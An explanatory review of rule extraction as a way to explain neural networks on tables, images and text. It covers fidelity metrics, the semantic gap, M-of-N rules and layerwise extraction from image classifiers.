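# Limits of rule-based explanations for models of text and images

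## Rules, unstructured data and the semantic gap

A rule-based explanation restates what a trained machine-learning model does as if-then statements that a person can read. The idea came out of neural-symbolic computing, a field of the late 1980s that tried to combine neural networks, which learn from examples, with the explicit logic of earlier AI programs. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first extraction method to 1988 and counts 81 distinct methods since. Most of these take inputs that are already discrete, such as yes-or-no answers or categories. Most also came from work on small networks, with at most three hidden layers (rows of computing units between the input and the output).

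Practitioners call photographs and sentences unstructured data because their raw elements, pixels and words, are not columns with a fixed meaning. The pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one picture and a coat sleeve in the next. Before anyone can write a rule for such inputs, someone has to find the conditions it will use.

### What a rule set is and how to measure one

Take a bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans. A rule set for that network might read:

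- If income is at least £30,000 and the applicant has missed no payments, approve.
- If the loan is under £2,000 and the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

Each condition, such as "the applicant has a guarantor", is a predicate (some papers write "literal") that is either true or false of a given applicant. This set has two rules and four predicates, not counting the default. Such counts measure rule complexity. A stricter measure is the length of the whole formula with every abbreviation written out. The difference matters for images, where a short rule can use a predicate with a very long definition.

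Suppose the bank now runs both the network and the rules on 1,000 past applications for which it knows the right answer. If the two agree on 940 of them, the rules have a fidelity of 94%. If the rules give the right answer on 830, they have an accuracy of 83%. For a model $f$, a rule set $R$ and $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) = f(x_i)] \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) = y_i]$$

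The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The network's accuracy is defined the same way, with $f$ in place of $R$. Rules with high accuracy but low fidelity would explain the network poorly, even though they would make a decent lending policy.

Coverage and precision are measures of a single rule. If the income rule applies to 400 of the 1,000 applicants, its coverage is 40%. If the network approves 392 of those 400, the rule's precision is 98%.

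The three lines above are a global explanation, since they cover every possible applicant. A local explanation covers one prediction. For example, this applicant earns £34,000 and has missed no payments, and that is enough for the network to approve. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, rates local rules as more faithful than global ones, which is unsurprising because they cover much less. Even so, 78 of the 81 rule-extraction methods counted by El Mekkaoui and colleagues attempt the harder task of global explanation.

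### Extraction from weights and from behaviour

Decompositional extraction methods examine a network one unit at a time, search for combinations of incoming signals that switch the unit on, and write down each combination as a rule. They then merge the rules layer by layer until the conditions mention only the network's inputs. Pedagogical extraction methods feed many inputs into the network, record the outputs, and train a simpler model on the pairs, without examining the network's units. The simpler model is usually a decision tree, in which every path from the root to a leaf is one rule. Some methods combine the two approaches.

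Taking the network apart to extract rules takes a lot of computation, because a unit with $n$ yes-or-no inputs has $2^n$ input combinations to search, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty. The approach also assumes that each hidden unit behaves like a true-or-false variable and stands for something meaningful in the domain, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues doubt. Networks learn distributed representations, in which many units together encode one concept and each unit helps encode many concepts, so a rule about a single unit may not correspond to any particular concept.

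Pedagogical methods need no such assumption, so the same review judges them the best fit for deep networks. However, they only approximate the network and can miss its behavior where few inputs were sampled. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, a 2020 survey, warns more broadly that rules extracted from deep networks can become very complicated and that extraction is hard to scale to complex input data.

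Both approaches usually produce statements about the network's inputs, so how readable those statements are depends on what the inputs are.

### Tables, where the columns already have names

In the loan example, a bank employee did the hard part long before the network existed by deciding that there would be a column for income, what counts as income, and in which currency to record it. Turning such a column into a predicate takes only a threshold or a category.

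*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) shows how far extraction can go under these conditions. Its decompositional algorithm derives rules from the network's weights. It uses a property of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common type of unit today, which outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Within any region of inputs where the same units are switched on, the network up to its final threshold is a linear function. NN2Rules finds those regions and describes each by the column values that put an input there.

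Their worked example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Write $x = 1$ for a red tomato and $x = 0$ for a yellow one, and $s = 1$ for a medium or big tomato and $s = 0$ for a small one. The two hidden units then simplify to

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x + s - 3), \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + s - 1)$$

and the network outputs "ripe" when $n_1 + n_2 \geq 1$. For a yellow tomato both sums are zero or below, so both units output 0 and the answer is "not ripe". A small red one also gives 0 and 0. A medium or big red one gives 1 and 1, which clears the threshold. The rule set is therefore: if red and medium, ripe; if red and big, ripe; otherwise not ripe. It agrees with the network on every possible tomato.

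The same holds for the full rule list on real data, where fidelity is 1.000 by construction. Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public tables, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. Two of the tasks were predicting from census data whether a person earns over $50,000 a year (Adult Income) and predicting whether a car is acceptable to a buyer (Cars). They divided each numeric column into three bins. They then shortened every list by keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

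| Table | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity of short list on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 0.992 | 0.982 |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 0.985 | 0.531 |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 0.945 | 0.538 |

Shortening a rule list always lowers its fidelity, but the size of the drop has little to do with how many rules are removed. Removing more than 12,000 rules for Adult Income lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point, while removing 19 for Cars lowers it by five and a half points. A list can also differ from the network without being less accurate. The short list for Contraception disagrees with the network on about 4% of cases and is slightly more accurate (0.654 against 0.647).

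Lal and Mithal conclude that the lists can safely be pruned for readability, but the last column suggests that this needs a qualification. People often want an explanation precisely when the model has made a mistake, and the short list agrees with the network on barely more than half of the network's mistakes in Nursery. A decision tree fitted to the network's outputs, with no access to its weights, reaches 0.875 agreement on the same mistakes. There are few errors (the Cars fractions are consistent with as few as 13), so the exact values deserve little weight. The direction is plausible, because shortening keeps the parts of the list that the training data use, and errors tend to fall elsewhere.

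Even in this favorable setting, the full lists are long. The list for Adult Income has 12,802 rules, about seven times the number of distinct positive examples in the training data, so simply listing those examples would be shorter. The lists are long partly because the algorithm makes every rule start with the first column and proceed in order, which splits what could be one rule into several. The count also includes only the rules for a positive answer. Still, a reader can check each rule, because somebody has already defined terms such as "education" and "hours per week".

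In principle, the same procedure could be applied to a small black-and-white picture, 28 pixels on each side. With 784 columns and two values each, there are about $10^{236}$ possible inputs. If a computer could finish the job, it would produce an exact list of rules with a fidelity of 1.000. But a typical rule would begin "if the pixel in row 14, column 9 is dark and the pixel in row 14, column 10 is light and ...", and a reader could not learn from the list what the network looks for.

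### The semantic gap

Researchers building image search engines ran into this problem well before anyone tried to explain deep networks. In the 1990s they wanted people to be able to search images by content instead of by caption. Their programs could compute colour histograms, textures and outlines, but users didn't search in those terms. Wang, Mohamad and Ismail (2010), in *Approaches, Challenges and Future Direction of Image Retrieval*, give the example of a user who asks for a sunset rather than an image that contains red and yellow.

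Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000), in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, reviewed some 200 papers from this field and gave the definition of the semantic gap that later authors repeat. They defined it as a "lack of coincidence" between what a program can compute from a picture and what the picture means "for a user in a given situation". They blamed most of the disappointments with early systems on a failure to recognise this gap. Because the definition ties meaning to a user and a situation, the pixels alone cannot settle what a picture is "of".

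Smeulders and colleagues already describe "category-based rules", which list the characteristics that all members of a class share, such as the spout of a teapot. They add that such rules appear almost exclusively in narrow domains, meaning collections in which appearance varies little and predictably. A person can easily tell whether an object has a spout, but getting a program to do so was still a research problem in 2000.

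*Mind the Gap* (Hare, Lewis and colleagues, 2006) divides the semantic gap into two parts, one between computed descriptors and object labels and the other between labels and full meaning. A system may correctly label the people and buildings in a picture and still miss that it shows a demonstration involving police and students. Even choosing labels is difficult. *Bridging the Gap between Semantics and Multimedia Processing* (Moreno, Lima and colleagues, 2019) points out that one object can take several labels, one label can refer to different objects, and the right choice may depend on the surroundings.

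Machine learning has since greatly narrowed the lower step, from pixels to object labels, and a modern classifier labels teapots easily. This helps less with explanation than one might expect, because the conditions the classifier uses to get from pixels to "teapot" are encoded in its weights and have no names. In image search the user had words that the program lacked, whereas rule extraction starts with a program that already makes the distinction and has to find words for how it does so.

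### Semantic match

*Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem from search to explanation. It criticises the heatmaps used in medical AI, coloured overlays that mark the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. The paper explains that tables are easy because a single value can have meaning on its own. A clinician can learn something from a systolic blood pressure of 180 even if every other column is blank, whereas the colour of one pixel means nothing by itself. Only a pattern across many pixels, such as the shape and colour of a dog's head, has a meaning, and a person assigns that meaning by eye.

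Interpreting a heatmap by eye can mislead. Cinà and colleagues reprint an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a classifier labels a dog as a Siberian husky. The heatmap for that label highlights the snout and a paw, which looks reassuring, but the heatmap for why the same picture might be a transverse flute looks almost identical. The heatmaps only mark regions of the image, and the viewer supplied the word "snout".

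An explanation achieves a semantic match, in their terms, when it has a clearly defined meaning and an unambiguous translation into human terms with the same or nearly the same meaning. They propose a test. Suppose a heatmap for a picture of a dog seems to highlight the tail. Two questions follow:

- Does every input that produces a similar heatmap really show a highlighted tail?
- Does every input that shows a tail produce a similar heatmap?

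Pictures of panthers are also a fair test of the word "tail", even though they have a different label, because a model that relies on tails may do so for any animal that has one.

The argument applies to rules with hardly any change. A predicate such as "a tail is present" is a name given to a computed quantity. One can check how often a tail is present when the quantity is high, and how often the quantity is high when a tail is present. If either share is low, the name is misleading. Tabular data doesn't need this check, because each feature was named first and then measured to fit the name. Cinà and colleagues offer this as a conceptual sketch without data, and they don't specify how similar two explanations must be to count as "similar", a choice that in practice would often determine the result.

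They also note that an explanation can use words that everybody understands in the same way and still fail to represent what the model does. Rules therefore need one measurement of how well a predicate matches its name and another of how faithfully the rules represent the model.

In the preprint of the same paper, Cinà and colleagues place text between tables and images, because some words carry meaning by themselves while others get it only from context. "Refund" is informative wherever it occurs, but "sick" may describe a patient or praise a guitar solo. So a predicate like "the word *sick* occurs" describes the string clearly but leaves the writer's meaning unclear.

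### No predicate, or the wrong name

Attempts to label the parts of a network with words fail in two ways that need different remedies. Sometimes no existing word describes what a part responds to, or an incorrect word gains wide acceptance because it seems to fit.

In an image classifier, features that lack a word are most common in the early layers, which respond to simple local patterns. *CoSy* (2024) tested four automatic naming methods on 50 random neurons from each of several depths of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The methods struggled with the early layers and tended to return high-level concepts there anyway. English has no everyday word for a particular slanted transition from greenish to dark, but a method that must answer with a phrase will return one even if it doesn't fit.

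The design of a naming method can make this worse. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) introduces DnD, a method that captions images and then derives a neuron's name from the captions. According to the paper, DnD probably cannot detect purely visual elements such as contrast or spatial arrangement. Captions seldom mention contrast, so a name derived from them is unlikely to include it.

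Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, cause the same problem higher in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) treats them as a main obstacle to analysing single neurons and attributes them to compression: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. A predicate for such a unit could be "a cat's face, or the front of a car", but a rule with that condition explains little. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is inactive on most inputs, and the hope is that it will be easier to name than a neuron.

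Wrong names are harder to notice. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024), which ranks candidate phrases for directions inside an image network, gives the example of insects and the colour green. Photographs of insects tend to be green, and when a collection lacks variety, it is often impossible to tell from whole images which of two such correlated concepts a direction represents. A rule with the condition "an insect is present" would then have high fidelity on that collection even if the network responds to foliage. The remedy is to find pictures that show one without the other, such as a beetle on brown bark and a leaf with nothing on it, rather than more pictures of the usual kind.

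Smeulders and colleagues give an example in which certain shades of blue in the upper part of a picture help distinguish outdoor scenes from others. The predicate "the top of the picture is blue" describes what the rule tests, and a rule that uses it can be accurate. Renaming the predicate "sky is visible" makes the rule easier to read without changing what it computes, but the new name is false for a room with a blue wall. Fidelity and accuracy don't depend on the name, so neither can detect the error.

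### Variation as a difficulty of its own

Suppose there are no naming problems. A picture is again 28 pixels on each side, and a brightness threshold makes each pixel either dark or light. This step is called binarisation, and researchers also apply it to the activations inside networks. The concept to detect is a fixed pattern of three by three pixels, say a small plus sign. Every predicate, such as "the pixel in row 5, column 8 is dark", is now as clear as possible.

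Nine such predicates joined by "and" detect the plus sign in one place. But its top left corner can sit in any of 26 rows and any of 26 columns:

$$(28 - 3 + 1)^2 = 26 \times 26 = 676$$

A rule set over pixels needs 676 conjunctions to cover every position of the plus sign, with 6,084 mentions of a pixel. If people draw the sign in ten slightly different ways, each variant needs its own 676 conjunctions, which brings the total to 6,760 conjunctions and 60,840 mentions. Some techniques shorten such rule sets. M-of-N rules, for instance, require any *m* of *n* conditions to hold, so they tolerate a stray pixel, but they do not help when the whole sign moves.

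Sentences behave in the same way. In "The film was hardly worth the money", "film" can be replaced with "movie" or "picture", "hardly" with "barely" or "scarcely", and "money" with "price" or "ticket", which gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ versions of one complaint. A seven-word sentence can begin at 44 places in a 50-word review, so a rule set that specifies the position of each word needs $27 \times 44 = 1{,}188$ conjunctions. Predicates that test whether a word occurs anywhere would remove the factor of 44, but they would also accept "the money was hardly worth the film". These paraphrases are the easy ones, because they keep the same sentence structure and only swap individual words. "I want those two hours back" makes much the same complaint but shares no content word with the original, so it needs separate rules.

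The semantic gap does not cause this growth. Each condition about a pixel or a word has one meaning, a name that fits it, and a truth value that anyone can check. The rule set is enormous because one meaning can have many appearances, and a rule over raw elements has to list them. Smeulders and colleagues make a similar distinction. In addition to the semantic gap, they define a sensory gap between an object in the world and the information in a recording of it, which they attribute to viewpoint, lighting, clutter and objects that hide one another. They also describe broad domains, such as all the images on the internet, as having "unlimited and unpredictable variability" in appearance even for the same meaning. Frontal portraits against a plain background form a narrow domain. Pictures of the same faces in a crowd outdoors form a broader one because the faces vary more in appearance, even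 though the meaning of "face" is just as clear.

In practice, variation and the semantic gap often occur together, and Smeulders and colleagues observe that the gap is generally wide in broad domains. Each can also occur alone. The plus sign, for example, has variation but no gap. A camera fixed above a conveyor belt removes most of the variation, but an engineer may still find no word for what some unit in the inspection network responds to.

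A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, has filters that each respond to one local pattern wherever it occurs. A filter for the plus sign uses the same nine weights at all 676 positions. A rule can similarly use the predicate "a plus sign is present somewhere", so that one rule with one predicate replaces 676 conjunctions. This makes the explanation very short if length is measured by counting predicates, but the formula is as long as before when written out in pixels. Whether the reader has understood anything now depends on whether "a plus sign is present" accurately describes what the filter detects.

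## Rules for each layer of an image classifier

A filter or any other hidden unit can serve as a predicate only if it behaves like one, and trying to write a rule for it is a direct test. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) does this for every layer of several small image classifiers. If the critics of decompositional extraction are right about single units, such rules should be either wrong or too long to read, so the experiment measures the rules' error and length. The work dates from a 2019 workshop, and the networks are tiny by present standards. Odense's doctoral thesis, *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (2019), reports the same work at greater length and adds some tests.

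### M-of-N rules

An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of its N conditions are true. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave an example that makes clear why this form suits neural networks. A unit Z has seven yes-or-no inputs and switches on when their weighted sum exceeds 10.9. Three of the inputs (A, C and F) have weights of about 6.1, and the other four have weights of about 1.1. Any two strong inputs add up to 12.2, which is enough. One strong input together with all four weak ones gives

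$$6.1 + 4 \times 1.1 = 10.5$$

which is not. The weak inputs therefore never change the outcome, and "at least 2 of A, C and F" describes the unit exactly. Without the M-of-N form, the same rule would read "A and C, or A and F, or C and F".

Towell and Shavlik translated biologists' rules about DNA into a network, trained it, and read the revised rules back out. Every unit therefore had a name before training, an advantage that image classifiers don't offer. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training would not change a unit's meaning much and that each unit is always either fully on or fully off. They say that networks with random starting weights violate these assumptions, and image classifiers usually start with random weights.

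### Turning activations into predicates

Odense and d'Avila Garcez use networks whose units take continuous values, so each unit needs a threshold before it can appear in a rule. They choose thresholds by information gain, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a network labels half of a set of pictures "1" and the other half "7", so the uncertainty about the label is one bit. A threshold that separates all the 1s from all the 7s removes the whole bit, while one that leaves an even mix on both sides removes none of it.

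For each hidden unit, the algorithm picks the threshold that removes the most uncertainty about the network's label. The predicate H means that the unit is above this threshold. For each of the unit's inputs, the algorithm then picks the threshold that removes the most uncertainty about H. An input with a negative weight is negated in the rule.

A filter has one unit for each position in the picture, or 784 for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The algorithm writes a rule only for the position with the highest information gain, and even that gain can be very small. Odense's thesis reports a gain of 0.05 for the best position of one filter in a network trained on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A yes-or-no predicate could in principle supply a full bit, so knowing whether that unit is on does little to identify the garment.

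### The search and the price of length

A unit with 25 inputs, such as one that covers a patch of five by five pixels, has about 419 million possible M-of-N rules, even with the thresholds and negations fixed. Odense and d'Avila Garcez reduce this number by sorting the inputs by the size of their weights. A rule with four conditions must then use the four inputs with the largest weights, and the same applies to rules of every other length. That leaves $1 + 2 + \dots + 25 = 325$ candidates, plus the two trivial rules "always on" and "always off".

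The thesis proves that this shortcut finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary and every combination of them is equally represented. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so some combinations are much more common than others. The shortcut is therefore a heuristic for image networks, since two strongly weighted inputs may carry nearly the same information, and a better rule might replace one of them with an input further down the list.

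Each candidate rule $R$ receives a loss, and the algorithm keeps the rule with the lowest:

$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\, C(R)$$

Here $E$ is one minus the rule's fidelity to the unit. $C$ is the rule's complexity, and $\beta$ sets how much accuracy the search will give up for a shorter rule. To measure complexity, they write the rule out using only "and", "or" and "not" and count the predicates, which gives $M\binom{N}{M}$. For a 5-of-13 rule this is

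$$5 \times \binom{13}{5} = 5 \times 1{,}287 = 6{,}435$$

or 1,287 conjunctions of five predicates each. A 3-of-4 rule stands for four conjunctions of three predicates, 12 in all. They then take the logarithm and divide by the largest value possible for a unit with $n$ inputs, so that the score runs from 0 to 1:

$$C(R) = \frac{\log\left(M\binom{N}{M}\right)}{\log\left(K\binom{n}{K}\right)}, \qquad K = \left\lceil \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

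With 25 inputs, the 5-of-13 rule scores 0.49 and the 3-of-4 rule 0.14.

Both rules describe the same first-layer unit in a Fashion MNIST network. As $\beta$ rises, the search moves from the 5-of-13 rule to the 3-of-4 rule and finally to a single pixel. The errors are 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%, assuming that the paper's percent signs are a mistake, for which there is good evidence below. Going from 6,435 predicates to 12 is worthwhile because it adds less than two percentage points of error, but going from four pixels to one is not, because it adds almost nine.

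Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the effect of these shortcuts by comparing their search with CORELS, a slower algorithm that provably finds the best rule list for a given penalty on length. On a small network trained on the car-buying table from the previous section, CORELS reached 93.4% agreement in the first layer and the M-of-N search 90.3%, at similar complexity. In the second layer, they reached 99.05% and 98.4%. The gap is modest, but the comparison covers only very small networks. CORELS ran out of memory on a single-layer network for DNA data with 58 columns, which ruled out using it to check the results on images.

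### Results for the hidden layers

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. All three have the same four layers:

- a convolutional layer with 16 filters
- a convolutional layer with 8 filters
- a layer of 128 units, each connected to everything in the layer before
- a final softmax layer, which turns the 128 values into a probability for each digit

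The first network uses ReLU units in its convolutional layers, and all its layers train together on the digit labels. The second is the same except that it uses tanh units, whose output ranges from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends. The third is an autoencoder with an added final layer. Its first three layers learn to reproduce the picture without labels, and then only the final layer trains on the digit labels. The tests of the rules used 5,000 pictures.

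In the ReLU and tanh networks, the third layer was the hardest to describe, clearly harder than the two convolutional layers below it. Its rules had a higher error even with no limit on their length. So depth alone doesn't make units easier to describe with rules, although people often say that higher layers hold more abstract concepts.

The lowest error in each layer was about the same for the ReLU and tanh networks, but the tanh network's rules could be much shorter before the error rose. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that this is because tanh flattens out, which leaves fewer inputs with a small effect. The autoencoder's hidden layers were generally the easiest to describe with rules. In what appears to be a comparison of second layers, its rules had an error of 6.1% at a complexity of 0.144, against 6.6% at 0.18 for tanh. Among shorter rules, tanh did better, with an error of 8.4%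 at 0.048, against 9.6% at 0.053 for the autoencoder.

The errors of 6% to 10% are for single units, and a description of the whole network would have to combine many such errors.

### The final layer

The final layer of the two networks trained end to end was far easier to explain with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez repeated the test on Fashion MNIST and on the Olivetti faces, a small set of portraits of 40 people. The last column of this table was calculated by putting the reported complexity back into their formula.

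| Pictures | Units feeding the final layer | Agreement, no penalty on length | Agreement, $\beta = 0.1$ | Complexity, $\beta = 0.1$ | Predicates in a rule of that complexity, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.024 | about 70 |
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.06 | about 200 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,024 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.06 | about $10^{18}$ |

The MNIST row also shows that the percent sign is wrong in the paper's average error for the final layer, given as 0.013% at a complexity of 0.087. The most accurate MNIST rules in the table, found with no penalty on length, agree with the network 99.6% of the time, an error of 0.4%, and a shorter rule from the same search can't do better. If 0.013 is a fraction, the error is 1.3%, which matches the 98.7% in the table. The thesis repeats the 0.013%, but elsewhere it equates an error of 0.061 with an accuracy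 of 93.9%. The errors of 6% to 10% for the second layer do seem to be percentages.

The 98.7% agreement is less impressive than it looks because each output unit separates one digit from the other nine, so a rule that never fires would already agree with the network on about 90% of pictures. For the faces, with 40 people, such a rule would reach about 97.5%. The figure is also an average over ten rules. If each is wrong on 1.3% of pictures, all ten could be right on as few as 87% of pictures. A low complexity score does not guarantee a short rule either, because the scale grows with the number of inputs. MNIST and Fashion MNIST both score 0.06, but in the Fashion MNIST network at least one of the ten rules must list more than 50 units to produce that average.

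The paper contradicts itself about the autoencoder. Its abstract includes autoencoders among the networks whose final layer is "highly explainable by rule extraction", but its results section reports that no rule of any complexity was accurate for that layer of the autoencoder. The thesis agrees with the results section and limits the finding of high explainability to networks trained end to end. This is more plausible, because end-to-end training shapes the last hidden layer to make the digits easy to separate, while the autoencoder's hidden layers only had to preserve the picture.

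Agreement also depends on the test pictures. Odense and d'Avila Garcez made 1,000 adversarial examples, MNIST pictures with small alterations chosen so that the network misclassifies them, and replaced the network's final layer with rules. The rules classified 376 of them correctly and the network none. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it is a weakness in an explanation, because the rules disagree with the network on every one of these pictures that they classify correctly. Their fidelity on these pictures is therefore at most 62.4%. Some of the shortened rule lists for tables also matched the network poorly on its mistakes.

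### A rule for one face

The best rule in the thesis predicts when the network will label a portrait as person 32. It uses only 5 of the 256 available units and predicts that label when at least three of five conditions hold: units 71 and 154 are above their thresholds, and units 228, 238 and 246 are below theirs. The rule agrees with the network on every portrait in the collection, including those used for training.

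Odense tried to identify what unit 154 detects using LIME, a method that blanks out regions of a picture and estimates how much each one matters, and synthetic images generated to maximize the unit's activation. Both methods highlighted the shoulders, the jaw and the area around an eye. None of the rule's five conditions picked out a single local region, and he concedes that the synthetic images are too vague for a precise analysis. The rule therefore has perfect fidelity on these portraits, but nobody can say what its five conditions represent. The prominence of the shoulders is still a useful clue that the face classifier may rely on more than faces.

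Odense proposes this combination as a general method, using rules to explain the last step and pictures to illustrate the units in those rules. Unlike a heatmap alone, it shows how many of the conditions have to change before the label changes. But it leaves the viewer to name the conditions, with all the risks that Cinà and colleagues describe for heatmaps.

### True inputs at every layer

To test a rule for the third layer, Odense and d'Avila Garcez ran each picture through the actual network and applied the thresholds to the values arriving at that layer. If they had used the output of their second-layer rules instead, mistakes from the lower layers would have accumulated, and a bad score for the third layer could have been caused by errors in the first.

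Rules from successive layers also may not connect, because the algorithm chooses thresholds separately for each rule. A unit might count as "on" above 0.5 in the rule that predicts it but above 0.7 in the next layer's rule that uses it. Odense describes ways to align the thresholds but did not chain the rules together, arguing that the chain could be no better than its least accurate layer.

The experiment therefore never measured how often a complete set of rules, from pixels to digit, would match the network. The 98.7% covers only the step from the last hidden layer to the label. Suppose a final rule has five conditions and lower rules get each of them right 94% of the time, independently. All five are then right 73% of the time ($0.94^5$). An M-of-N rule would tolerate some of these mistakes, because a 3-of-5 rule with all five conditions true still fires if one of them is wrongly computed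 as false. Odense infers from the results for separate layers that no accurate chain of rules exists for these networks. He may well be right, but errors in units that barely affect the label might do little harm.

### The argument from distributed representation

The usual explanation for why hidden layers are hard to describe with rules is distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over many units. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where it explains how a limited number of neurons can represent an almost unlimited variety of stimuli.

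If Towell and Shavlik's unit Z had forty weak inputs instead of four, ten of them would add up to 11, enough to switch the unit on without A, C or F. The rule "at least 2 of A, C and F" would miss all such cases, and no short rule could replace it, because the weak inputs matter a great deal together but not individually. Odense and d'Avila Garcez believe that this happens in the third layer, where many inputs are too unimportant to be included in a rule but jointly have a significant effect.

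They note that their search is heuristic, so a more thorough one might find shorter and more accurate rules, and they leave open whether the limits come from the networks or the method. The method considers only M-of-N rules and gives each unit a single threshold, which discards the difference between slightly and strongly active units. Odense also shows in the thesis that propositional logic can describe any feed-forward network to any desired accuracy. Rules for the third layer therefore exist, and the dispute is about whether any are short enough to read.

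A small follow-up test in the thesis supports the idea that the choice of units matters. Odense replaced the individual units of a layer with principal components, weighted mixtures of units that capture the main directions in which the activations vary, and extracted rules again. The autoencoder's final layer, which no rule had described well before, became much easier to describe. The final layers of the networks trained end to end, which had been easy to describe, became hard. The other layers hardly changed. Odense calls these preliminary results inconclusive, but they suggest that rules can fail to describe a layer because their predicates are about the wrong quantities.

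Later research has largely moved in this direction. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis that a model has many more features than neurons and stores them as nearly perpendicular directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found evidence consistent with this hypothesis in deep image models. But single neurons still carry some meaning. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) cites an earlier finding that axes become harder to interpret when a network's activations are rotated so that each new axis mixes many neurons. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) still called the literature undecided on whether to interpret neurons or groups of them.

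Training seems to matter in much larger models too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 human responses about features in six vision transformers, a newer kind of image model. People found the features of general-purpose foundation models harder to interpret than those of models of the same size trained on labels. This only partly agrees with the MNIST results, where training without labels made the hidden layers easier to describe and only the final layer harder. The study tested whether people could make sense of features, but a feature that people understand may still not fit into a short rule.

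### Extraction from larger networks

In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) tackled the step that Odense left out, from the hidden layers back to the inputs. Earlier algorithms replaced each condition of a rule with rules about the layer below, then wrote a separate rule for every combination. A rule with five conditions, each with four possible replacements, becomes $4^5 = 1{,}024$ rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer down.

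Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, first learns rules that predict the network's label from each hidden layer. It then checks which training examples satisfy the entire "if" part of each rule, and learns new rules that predict this directly from the network's inputs. Four alternatives now yield four rules, with no chain through the intermediate layers. ECLAIRE's running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and the data, while that of the earlier algorithms grew exponentially. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that its rule sets were also more accurate and shorter, on tasks that include breast cancer prognosis and particle detection.

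The ECLAIRE experiments used multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutional layers. The method could in principle handle an image classifier, but however fast the search, its final rules would consist of thresholds on individual inputs, which in a photograph are pixels. *ERIC Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions* (Townsend, 2020) instead uses whole filters as the conditions in its rules.

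## Rules built from the filters of a scene classifier

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) extracts rules from a network that classifies photographs of roads. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) keeps most of that design but replaces the rule learner and adds a program that names the filters. Both rely on an earlier finding that networks trained to recognise scenes develop filters in their last layers that respond to whole objects. If that holds, a rule for "bathroom" can refer to bathtubs instead of pixels.

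Both groups used VGG16, an image classifier with thirteen convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 filters. A few dense layers, in which every unit receives all the values from the layer before, then turn the filters' output into a label. The rules replace these dense layers.

### From a filter's map to true or false

For each picture, a filter produces a map, a grid of numbers that are large where the filter's pattern occurs. Both methods reduce the map to a single number, its norm. ERIC adds up the absolute values in the grid, while NeSyFOLD squares the values, adds them and takes the square root.

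This step discards position, so a rule that requires a bed and a window can't also require the bed to be under the window. The choice of norm also matters. One strong response of 8 and eight weak responses of 1 have the same norm in ERIC, but in NeSyFOLD their norms are 8 and 2.8. Townsend and colleagues found in preliminary tests that ERIC's norm gave higher fidelity. Padalkar and colleagues use the other norm and don't compare the two.

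Next comes binarisation. ERIC counts a filter as active when its norm is above its average over the training pictures. NeSyFOLD uses a threshold that also depends on how much the norms vary:

$$\theta_k = 0.6\,\bar{a}_k + 0.7\,s_k$$

Here $\bar{a}_k$ is the mean and $s_k$ the standard deviation of the norms of filter $k$ over the training pictures.

Suppose there are four training pictures, and one filter's norms for them are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then

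$$\bar{a} = 5, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{9 + 1 + 1 + 9}{4}} \approx 2.24, \qquad \theta \approx 0.6 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 2.24 \approx 4.57$$

The pictures with norms 2 and 4 become "false" and those with 6 and 8 become "true". No rule can distinguish 6 from 8, although the dense layers receive the original values and may treat them differently. Norms 4 and 6 are no further apart than 6 and 8, but they get opposite truth values. If slightly brighter light raises a norm from 4.5 to 4.6, across the threshold, the condition changes from false to true and the picture may fall under a different rule, even though the input to the dense layers has hardly changed.

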